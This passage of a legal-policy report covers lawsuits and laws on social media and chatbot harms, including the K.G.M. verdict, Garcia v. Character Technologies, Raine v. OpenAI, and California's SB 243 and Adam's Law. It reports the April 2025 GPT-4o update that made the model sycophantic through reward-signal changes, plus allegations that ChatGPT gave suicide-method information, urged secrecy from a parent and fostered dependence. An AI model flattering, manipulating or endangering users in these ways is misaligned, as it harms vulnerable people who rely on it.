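Kuhl let the plaintiffs sue for negligence instead, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence depends largely on what a company knew and did, whereas strict product liability can apply to a defective product even if the company was careful. This suited the plaintiffs' allegations that the companies had deliberately designed their platforms to maximize use and should have foreseen the harm to children.

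Harm that builds up over months of conversation is easier to describe as a company's negligent conduct toward a user than as a flaw in a product on the day it was sold. But negligence requires proving more about the company than product liability does. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend product liability to social media.

### Harm from features and harm from posts

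Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content that others supply. Meta and Google argued that it barred these cases, because people use social media to look at other people's posts.

Kuhl asked what the companies would have to do to meet the duty that the plaintiffs claimed. Section 230 bars the claim if they would have to remove or change users' posts, but not if they could meet the duty by changing their own features, even if the harm would not have occurred without any posts. The table gives examples from her 2023 ruling.

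| Alleged cause of harm | Can the claim go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Continuous scrolling and autoplay that make it hard to stop | Yes |
| Notifications that wake children at night | Yes |
| Company filters that encourage unhealthy concern about appearance | Yes |
| Accounts that let children hide their use from parents | Yes |
| Users' posts that promote anorexia | No |

She relied partly on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 federal case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. Section 230 didn't protect Snap, because it could have removed the filter without altering anything its users wrote. In an earlier case, a man had used a networking site to find a drug dealer and died of fentanyl poisoning. The site's algorithms had recommended groups about drugs, but Section 230 protected the site because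 the claim concerned the publication and recommendation of other people's posts.

Recommendations are therefore hard to classify. A rule against recommending pro-anorexia posts is a content rule even when an algorithm applies it. But a limit on how long the algorithm is designed to keep a child watching, whatever the subject, is much closer to a design duty.

The companies also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Kuhl compared the platforms' design features to the paper and binding of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, and the posts to the sonnets. The comparison is imperfect. It fits a notification at 3 a.m. better than a personalized feed, which selects what the user sees next in a way that a book's binding does not.

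In November 2025, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) considered whether K.G.M.'s own evidence was strong enough for a trial. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led her to content. Kuhl replied that a feature can still be a cause of harm if it drives someone to keep consuming harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. An expert witness supported the claim that such features can cause this kind of harm.

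A user's belief about which feature harmed her is weak scientific evidence. She can't know how she would have turned out with the same videos and no autoplay, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, pointed out that she had mental health problems before she used its app. But a civil jury needs only to find that a feature was more likely than not a substantial factor in one person's harm. It doesn't have to estimate an average effect across thousands of people, as the trials of chatbot use tried to do.

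Kuhl also had to distinguish a recent federal decision that treated the display of "likes" as speech. She noted that K.G.M. was suing over notifications that allegedly manipulated the time K.G.M. spent on a platform, not over the number of likes. A design duty can therefore still conflict with the First Amendment if it regulates what a feature communicates.

### How the warning claim differed

K.G.M. also claimed that the companies had failed to warn her. The companies replied that a warning would have made no difference because neither she nor her mother had read the terms of service. The Los Angeles Superior Court rejected this argument because her expert had proposed large, prominent warnings rather than more text in the terms of service.

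Her mother had learned of the dangers from the television program *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter began using the apps. She testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. That is easy to say in hindsight, but it shows how a warning might help even if the user can't stop, because it could reach a parent who isn't hooked and can take the phone away. An adult who lives alone with a companion app may have nobody to intervene.

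The two claims would also lead to different changes. Meta could answer the warning claim with a prominent notice and keep infinite scroll, but to answer the design claim it would have to alter the feature or show that keeping it was reasonable.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

TikTok and Snap settled before the five-week trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Kuhl repeatedly instructed the jurors not to consider the content K.G.M. had seen. The jurors had to decide whether the platforms' own design and operation had harmed her.

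On 25 March 2026, the jurors answered a separate set of questions for each company. The first two in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) were whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The third, which began the warning claim, was whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way. The jurors answered yes to all three, and gave the same answers in the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They also found that both companies had failed to warn users. The votes were 10 to 2, and California requires only nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case.

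The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. These sums are too small to change how either company designs its products, but the verdict could influence thousands of similar cases.

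The jurors' answers and the damages they awarded do not separate the effects of the design from those of the missing warnings. The *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* allowed jurors to award compensation if they found that either the negligent design or the failure to warn had caused harm. They gave one total, so the form does not show how much they would have awarded for the design alone.

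The verdict is also vague about what was wrong with the design. The first question concerned Instagram as a whole, so the jurors didn't have to say whether infinite scroll, notifications or some combination made it negligent. A company reading the K.G.M. verdict can tell that its overall design may be too risky for children, but not which change would have been enough. Martinez's case, by contrast, gave tire makers a specific bead design to copy. A content rule against self-harm instructions also gives developers much clearer guidance than the K.G.M. verdict does.

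Judge Kuhl refused to order a new trial on 9 June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that she also denied the companies' requests to overturn the verdict without a new trial. She rejected the First Amendment defense too, according to *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (Daily Journal, 2026).

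Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). If a higher court disagrees with Kuhl about Section 230, it could undo the verdict without deciding whether the features harmed anyone.

Other courts have allowed similar claims. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's attorney general sue Meta over features that allegedly exploit young users' vulnerability to addiction, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains. The legal scholar Eric Goldman thinks the court went much too far, writing in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) that its opinion severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and may eliminate it there.

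### A feed of drying paint

Critics of the verdict doubt that anyone can separate a feed's design from its content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) imagines an Instagram with the usual infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, in which every post is a video of paint drying. It argues that nobody would become addicted to this version, so the features must do their harm through the content they deliver, and a lawsuit over the features is really a lawsuit over speech.

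In a May 2026 motion, Meta similarly argued that the trial evidence repeatedly tied Kaley's problems to what she viewed rather than to autoplay or infinite scroll, according to AI Law Wiki's *Meta Section 230 Addiction Verdict May 2026* (2026).

Kuhl answered that content can be necessary for the harm without being the basis of the claim. Almost nothing on a social network could happen without users' posts, so if the presence of posts were enough to trigger Section 230, the companies would be immune for nearly everything they do. Immunity depends on whether they could have met their duty without changing the posts.

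The drying-paint thought experiment shows that interesting content is necessary for addiction, but not that the features contribute nothing. Martinez's tire couldn't have exploded without air in it, yet the bead affected the pressure at which it broke. An experiment that kept the posts interesting but removed the features would be more informative than either the thought experiment or K.G.M.'s testimony. If children then slept more and found it easier to stop, the features would be part of the cause.

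The objection is more persuasive for some harms than for others. If a girl develops an eating disorder after months of dieting videos, a jury can hardly ignore the videos when deciding what caused it. Lost sleep is easier to attribute to autoplay and notifications, because many different videos could keep a child awake. Kuhl instructed the jurors to separate these causes, but the verdict forms don't show how well they did so.

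AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* criticizes the plaintiff's lawyers for avoiding both Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating the platforms as defectively designed goods. Kuhl had refused to classify the platforms as products, but the negligence claim still put many of the same design questions before the jury. Goldman predicts in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* that social media companies will have to reconfigure their core services unless they win broad relief on appeal.

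Unlike a content rule, this line of cases can address dependence harm, because a jury may hold a company responsible for months of compulsive use even if every post would pass moderation. The argument about drying paint will need some revision for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the replies. That makes it harder to attribute the content to somebody else, but also harder to separate the content from the design.

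### Ordering a different design

A damages award leaves the company to decide what to change. A settlement or court order can specify the changes, which makes it closer to a design duty. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states, for example, included changes to the design of its services.

The plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases proposed 22 alternative designs. Some would be easy to inspect, such as a feed that ends, blocks on use at certain hours, and session limits that users can choose. The plaintiffs also wanted the companies to redesign their algorithms to limit "addictive engagement". This could do more good than blocking certain hours, but somebody would first have to define and measure addictive engagement.

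New Mexico sought both money and design changes in its case against Meta. *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (Brown, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for violating the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state also asked for an order requiring Meta to verify ages effectively, remove predators from the platform, and stop minors from sending encrypted messages. A judge was to consider these requests without a jury in a second phase starting on 4 May.

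Only some of these are design changes in a useful sense. Age verification is built into the service, but removing predators requires Meta to repeatedly judge particular users, much like content moderation. Each change can also create new risks. Brown objects that the changes states want would compromise everyone's online speech and privacy. Age checks may require adults to identify themselves, and a ban on encrypted messages would expose conversations that children have good reason to keep private. Under the Restatement's approach, these risks would count against the alternative design, just as road blowouts would have counted against the stronger bead.

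A fixed list of changes can become outdated too. If a company removes infinite scroll but finds another way to keep children online, it may comply with every item while compulsive use stays the same. An order could guard against this by requiring the company to measure sleep loss or failed attempts to stop, and to make further changes if these don't decrease. This would cost more to supervise, and the company would have an incentive to choose measures that make it look good.

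### A single test in the European Union

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, avoids several of these disputes. It counts software as a product, including cloud software, so a European court doesn't have to begin with the question that ended the product liability claims in Los Angeles. Information as such is still not a product, so parties can argue about whether the directive covers content.

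The directive applies the same test to design and warnings. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its labels and instructions, its foreseeable uses, and the needs of its intended users. The court also considers the product's ability to keep learning after release, which could matter for software that adapts to each user.

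Under this test, a warning is one consideration among several. According to the directive's introductory text, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which brings the EU close to comment l. The main difference is what the injured person must prove. Martinez had to show that a safer bead was available. Such evidence may help a European claimant, but they don't have to offer an alternative design. In the EU, the existence of a better product alone is not enough to prove a defect.

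A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult for someone who can't inspect the company's software. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if a company refuses. In technically complex cases, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows it is likely.

People can be compensated for psychological harm only if it is medically recognized. A user whose companion app contributed to a diagnosed depression could have a claim, but one who gradually stopped seeing friends without becoming ill probably would not.

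## The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

A chatbot company can't blame a harm on other people's posts, as a social media company can, but it can argue that its model's replies are speech and that the product's design is part of that speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was one of the first to consider this argument, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Character.AI is an app where people talk to customized characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer, the developer's two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, whose replies he may have taken as encouragement to die.

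In May 2025, Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about how the app affected Sewell.

### The app and the expression within it

Conway noted that courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products, and that they disagree about whether virtual platforms are products. According to the legal scholar Eric Goldman in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, she treated Character.AI as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

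The alleged defects that Conway classed as design issues included the app's failure to check users' ages and its lack of reporting mechanisms. A court can assess both without judging any of the chatbot's replies. An age check could have kept Sewell away from the romantic characters, whatever they wrote. A reporting button would probably have helped less, because a boy in love with a character has little reason to report it.

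Garcia also objected to characters that insisted they were real people, and to others with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Conway allowed her to base a claim of deceptive business practices on both. Goldman objects that a character's insistence on being real is editorial content, not marketing. This insistence is hard to place on either side of Conway's distinction. The developer could fix it only by changing what the characters write, but could do so for every user with a single change in training.

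The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Goldman questions whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app.

Conway also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because Google allegedly helped build and integrate the underlying model. This matters for design duties because many companion apps run on another company's model. Goldman fears that model makers would respond by refusing to let others build on their models.

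As Conway described it, the companies' free-speech defense relied on users' right to receive information. She accepted that the companies could invoke this right but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the companies had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026. No jury decided whether the missing age check contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

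### Whether a chatbot's design is its expression

Goldman calls the distinction between the app and its expression "completely nonsensical". He argues that developers express themselves through an app's design, so the First Amendment should protect design choices too. He also thinks nobody can describe a defect in such an app without discussing what the app communicates. He doubts that courts can order some of the fixes, because the Constitution bars the government from requiring age checks online.

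The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, has likewise argued that words remain speech when a chatbot generates them. Goldman also cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. The court wrote that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

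Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's text is speech in the ordinary sense. His point about age checks is weaker since June 2025, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages. Such requirements are therefore not banned outright, although a companion app differs from a pornography site.

The best reply to the rest of his argument is to ask what each proposed duty would require the company to change, as the judge in the K.G.M. case did for social media.

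| Duty | What the company would change | Does the duty depend on what anyone writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Check users' ages | Who can use the app | No |
| Limit the length of sessions | How long the chatbot is available | No |
| End the exchange when a user discusses suicide | Whether the chatbot replies | Yes, on the user's message |
| Stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings | The replies | Yes |

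A company could meet the first two duties without changing the text of any conversation, so they don't seem to be mainly restrictions on its expression. The third is worded like a design duty but works as a content category rule with a stronger penalty. The fourth regulates text directly, and Goldman's objection is strongest there.

Classing the text as speech would not end the case, and even the last two duties might survive, because courts can hold people liable for some kinds of speech. California, for example, makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. That law is hard to apply to a chatbot, though, because a model may have no intentions in the legal sense.

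The duties that are easiest to defend in court don't always have the best evidence behind them. In the four-week trial that varied a chatbot's friendliness, warmer replies increased attachment, while letting the model remember earlier conversations had little effect. But a duty to make companions less warm would change nearly every reply, which could make it harder to defend.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

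OpenAI has described how a design choice can change the way a chatbot treats all its users. On 24 April 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and four days later it started withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

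OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good replies. The model then writes its own replies, which OpenAI scores with several reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

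A simple example with two signals shows how this can happen. Let a reply's total reward be

R = w₁ × (main score) + w₂ × (user rating)

An honest reply has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.4, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main score counts, the honest reply scores higher. If the main score has a weight of 0.7 and the user rating 0.3, the honest reply gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favors flattery even though the main score has more than twice the weight of the user rating.

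A thumbs-up rates a single reply when someone reads it. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A training signal that judges replies one at a time can therefore be too narrow in the same way as content rules.

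OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Launch test for flattery | OpenAI had none |

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, but it didn't test for flattery. It was also researching emotional reliance, but didn't use that work in launch decisions.

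OpenAI launched the model because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". User approval is a poor test for flattery, because people tend to approve of being flattered. To find the problem, OpenAI would have needed a measure that doesn't improve when the model pleases people, such as how well users' decisions turned out.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when its metrics looked good. It added tests for flattery, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. These are design duties, but OpenAI adopted them voluntarily and can drop them.

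OpenAI noticed this flattery within two days of completing the rollout because it was blatant. A change that made people slightly lonelier over three months would not show up in two days of monitoring.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that update, so the case about his death concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, describes his chats, but no court has yet tested their account.

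The Raines say Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late fall. By March he was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day with it. Their allegations cover several kinds of harm:

| Allegation | Type of harm | What could address it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave practical information about suicide methods | Violation of a content rule | Reply-level rule |
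| It advised him not to open up to his mother | Harmful relational behavior | Reply-level rule with history |
| It validated whatever he confided, for months | Cumulative harm | Conversation-level rule or design duty |
| He came to treat it as his main confidant | Dependence harm | Design duty |

The first allegation is the most serious and the easiest for a content rule to cover. OpenAI already trained its models to withhold such information, so if the Raines are right, Adam's case was partly a failure to follow an existing rule.

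On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. The Raines cite a later test in which GPT-4o scored 73.5% on withholding self-harm instructions in conversations with several turns. It had scored 100% when OpenAI tested it with single prompts. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so length may not explain the whole gap.

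This looks like a textbook late violation, but the Raines call OpenAI's explanation a "distraction". They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. They blame changes that OpenAI had made to its rulebook:

- In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines called for a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", when a user requested self-harm content.
- In May 2024, new rules told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation".
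- In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations. The rules still said that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm.

The Raines read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless isn't obviously asking for such content. The 2025 rules still covered the worst replies the Raines describe.

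The instruction to stay in the conversation seems the more important change. Somebody who confides suicidal thoughts and receives a flat refusal may feel rejected, so staying may well be the best policy on a single night. But the passages that the Raines quote contain no limit on how many nights this could continue, and no guidance on what should happen if the user got worse.

### The design claims and the warning claims

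The Raines bring their design and warning claims under both strict product liability and negligence. Even if a court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the negligence claims could continue.

Their design claims cover OpenAI's conflicting instructions to the model, the lack of an automatic stop, and features that allegedly fostered dependence, including memory, a human-like manner and constant validation. Their warning claims are that OpenAI failed to tell families about dependence, the limits of its safeguards, and the particular risks to minors.

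A warning might have helped by alerting Adam's parents, who say they learned about the conversations only when they searched his devices after his death. The Raines also argue that a warning would have made Adam more skeptical of ChatGPT. This is less convincing, because by then he allegedly trusted the chatbot more than almost anyone.

### Flags that triggered nothing

The Raines allege that OpenAI's classifiers flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the Raines, OpenAI never ended a conversation, told his parents or sent him to a person who could help.

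OpenAI says it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as unsafe, though the classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe the content is. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have acted on flagged replies but not on flagged user messages.

If so, a better list of categories would not have helped, because the self-harm category had already worked. Like Llama Guard, OpenAI's classifiers only label text, and the system's design determines what happens next. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the labels could give the classifiers an excellent score and miss the failure.

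Deciding how to act on a flag is still difficult. Fewer than half of the 377 flags passed 50% confidence, and false alarms are a problem here, as they are for jailbreak detectors. Human review is also hard to scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 1,000 of them set off a high-confidence flag, reviewers would have 500,000 people to consider each week. A company could reserve human review for users whose flags keep increasing.

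The rising number of flags is a signal that no single message contains. The Raines say OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations and describe what this "would have revealed", which suggests they don't think it did. They also say the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. A classifier that judges an image without the conversation can easily make that mistake.

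The flags could also hurt OpenAI in court, because they help the Raines argue that the company knew Adam was in danger. A company might conclude that detecting less is safer. A law that required companies to look for such signals and act on them would remove that incentive.

### Ending the conversation as an alternative design

The Raines argue that ChatGPT would have been safer if it had ended conversations about suicide. They say OpenAI clearly could have designed it to do this, since ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted material and ends those conversations.

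Their examples support only part of this. In one, ChatGPT declines to provide the full text of a book. In another, it declines to draw a public figure and then invites Adam to ask for something else. In both, ChatGPT refuses a request but the user can continue the conversation. The examples suggest that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse every question about methods, which would have addressed the most serious allegation, but they don't show that ending the conversation would have been safer.

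An alternative design has to be safer overall, and the comparison with copyright fails on that point. A user who can't get song lyrics loses very little, but Adam had allegedly told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts, so suddenly ending the conversation might have left him more alone.

The Raines also mention a milder option. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it isn't human and can't provide the support needed, and by directing the user to someone they trust or a crisis line. This would interrupt the user's relationship with the chatbot without leaving them unsupported.

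OpenAI's own practice is a closer model than copyright. When OpenAI detects a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and may contact the police. In 2025 it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, but it could still have had a trained person read those conversations or alerted a parent. OpenAI has since introduced safety notifications for parents, which suggests that alerts were feasible, though it doesn't show that they would have saved Adam.

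### OpenAI's defense

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had shown signs of suicide risk for years before he used ChatGPT, which had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, because its terms prohibited minors from using it without a parent's consent and prohibited its use for self-harm.

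Adam's earlier suicide risk makes the cause of his death harder to establish. The Raines themselves quote him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history doesn't rule out their claim, because they need to show only that the design was a substantial factor. It may also count against OpenAI, because a careful company would plan for users who disclose such a history.

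The 100 referrals show that many replies contained something a good rule would require, but not that the other replies were safe. The Raines say ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and then kept discussing suicide. If both sides are right, these conversations would have scored well on a measure of how often ChatGPT mentions help.

The argument about misuse depends on what OpenAI could foresee. A ban in the terms of service does little to stop a suicidal teenager, and OpenAI clearly expected suicidal users, since it trained its model to respond to them.

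### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026, a California court brought together 12 cases against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

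The court has not decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. One judge is handling the 33 cases together, so a single ruling on this question could affect all of them.

A recent case depends less on forbidden content than Raine does. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas Mathias hadn't asked about. The father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

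A count of two words is very weak evidence, but if the father's account is accurate, the early conversations are a plausible case of cumulative harm, because each reply could pass as a philosophy lesson and a ban on discussing Stoicism would be unreasonable. The San Francisco Focal reports allegations that in later conversations Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it romanticized the deaths of ancient figures and later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. A rule that judged each reply with access to the conversation history could have caught these exchanges. Mathias died a few weeks before OpenAI announced the safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that emerges over time.

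As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether ChatGPT's design is defective or whether its output is speech. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled on a procedural question when he refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued for dismissal because the family was already suing in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

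A ruling on the free speech defense could come first from Florida, where a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also invokes the First Amendment, a defense the widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Because her case concerns help with violence, even a clear ruling might not settle how the law treats months of warm replies that are each harmless on their own.

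### The suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts may consider similar claims at once. Florida is also asking a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*).

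The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, for example by rating its app suitable from age 12 or 13, while knowing of dangers including encouragement of suicide and delusions. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

A deception claim avoids two of the hardest questions in Garcia, whether a chatbot is a product and whether its replies are protected speech. The claim would challenge OpenAI's own assurances to customers, and the First Amendment gives misleading advertising little protection. The states could also use OpenAI's admission about long conversations if they can show that the company knew of the weakness while it was still promising safety.

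The remedy may be narrow, however, because OpenAI could stop the deception by describing ChatGPT more cautiously, without changing how it behaves. The states also argue that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependency through flattery and imitated emotion. If a court accepted that argument, it would have to decide how warm a chatbot may be.

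## What companion chatbot laws require

Legislatures can limit a chatbot's warmth without waiting for a court ruling. California was among the first to regulate companion chatbots, with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. New York and China have since gone further, and California has replaced part of its law.

### SB 243 clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably isn't exempt, since many people also use it for companionship.

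| Duty | Kind of rule | Harm it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Warning | Dependence harm, weakly |
| Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services | Content rule within a design duty | Late violations |
| Publish details of the protocol | Reporting duty | None directly |
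| Tell known minors that they are talking to AI | Warning | Dependence harm, weakly |
| Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break | Warning | Dependence harm, weakly |
| Take reasonable measures against sexual images and direct sexual encouragement of known minors | Content rule | Late violations |
| Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Warning | Dependence harm, if a parent acts on it |
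| From July 2027, report crisis referrals and protocols to the state each year | Reporting duty | None directly |

The suicide protocol is the strongest of these. It applies whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, however long the conversation has run, so it should cover cases where safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. However, companies must maintain a protocol, and a company could argue that it had one even if the chatbot failed to follow it.

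The limits on sexual content apply only to sexual images and to statements that a minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A chatbot could write love letters to a 14-year-old without breaking either limit.

No clause in SB 243 deals with cumulative harm, and the bill doesn't mention flattery, memory or notifications. Under the law, a chatbot could tell a lonely user every night for a year that it was always there to talk.

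Only a long continuous session triggers the break reminder. Adam Raine's parents allege that he was spending nearly four hours a day with ChatGPT. A continuous four-hour session would trigger one reminder, but two two-hour sessions would trigger none. The requirement also applies only if the company knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. They must show that the violation caused the injury. For a missing reminder, this means showing that the user would have heeded it. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no publicly reported lawsuit or enforcement action under the law.

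### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors and creates a much longer set that starts in July 2027. The deletion has no delayed date, so it will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws do. Unless another law fills the gap, companies may have neither set of duties to minors for the first half of 2027.

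Several of the new duties concern the product rather than its replies. By default, a company must:

- limit a child to one hour in a session and two hours a day,
- turn off push notifications,
- turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, so it no longer benefits from not knowing how old they are.

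The memory rule comes close to directly regulating violations that occur late in a conversation. For users aged 16 and 17, the law allows memory by default only with effective controls against the "degradation" of safety measures, such as limits on long conversations. It also lets companies keep information they need for a child's safety, so ChatGPT could probably continue to use its safety summaries.

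Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward children. Some are familiar content categories, such as encouraging self-harm. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child disproportionately, discouraging breaks, and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A reviewer could look for most of these behaviors in a reply, much like the requirements in the Social AI Design Code.

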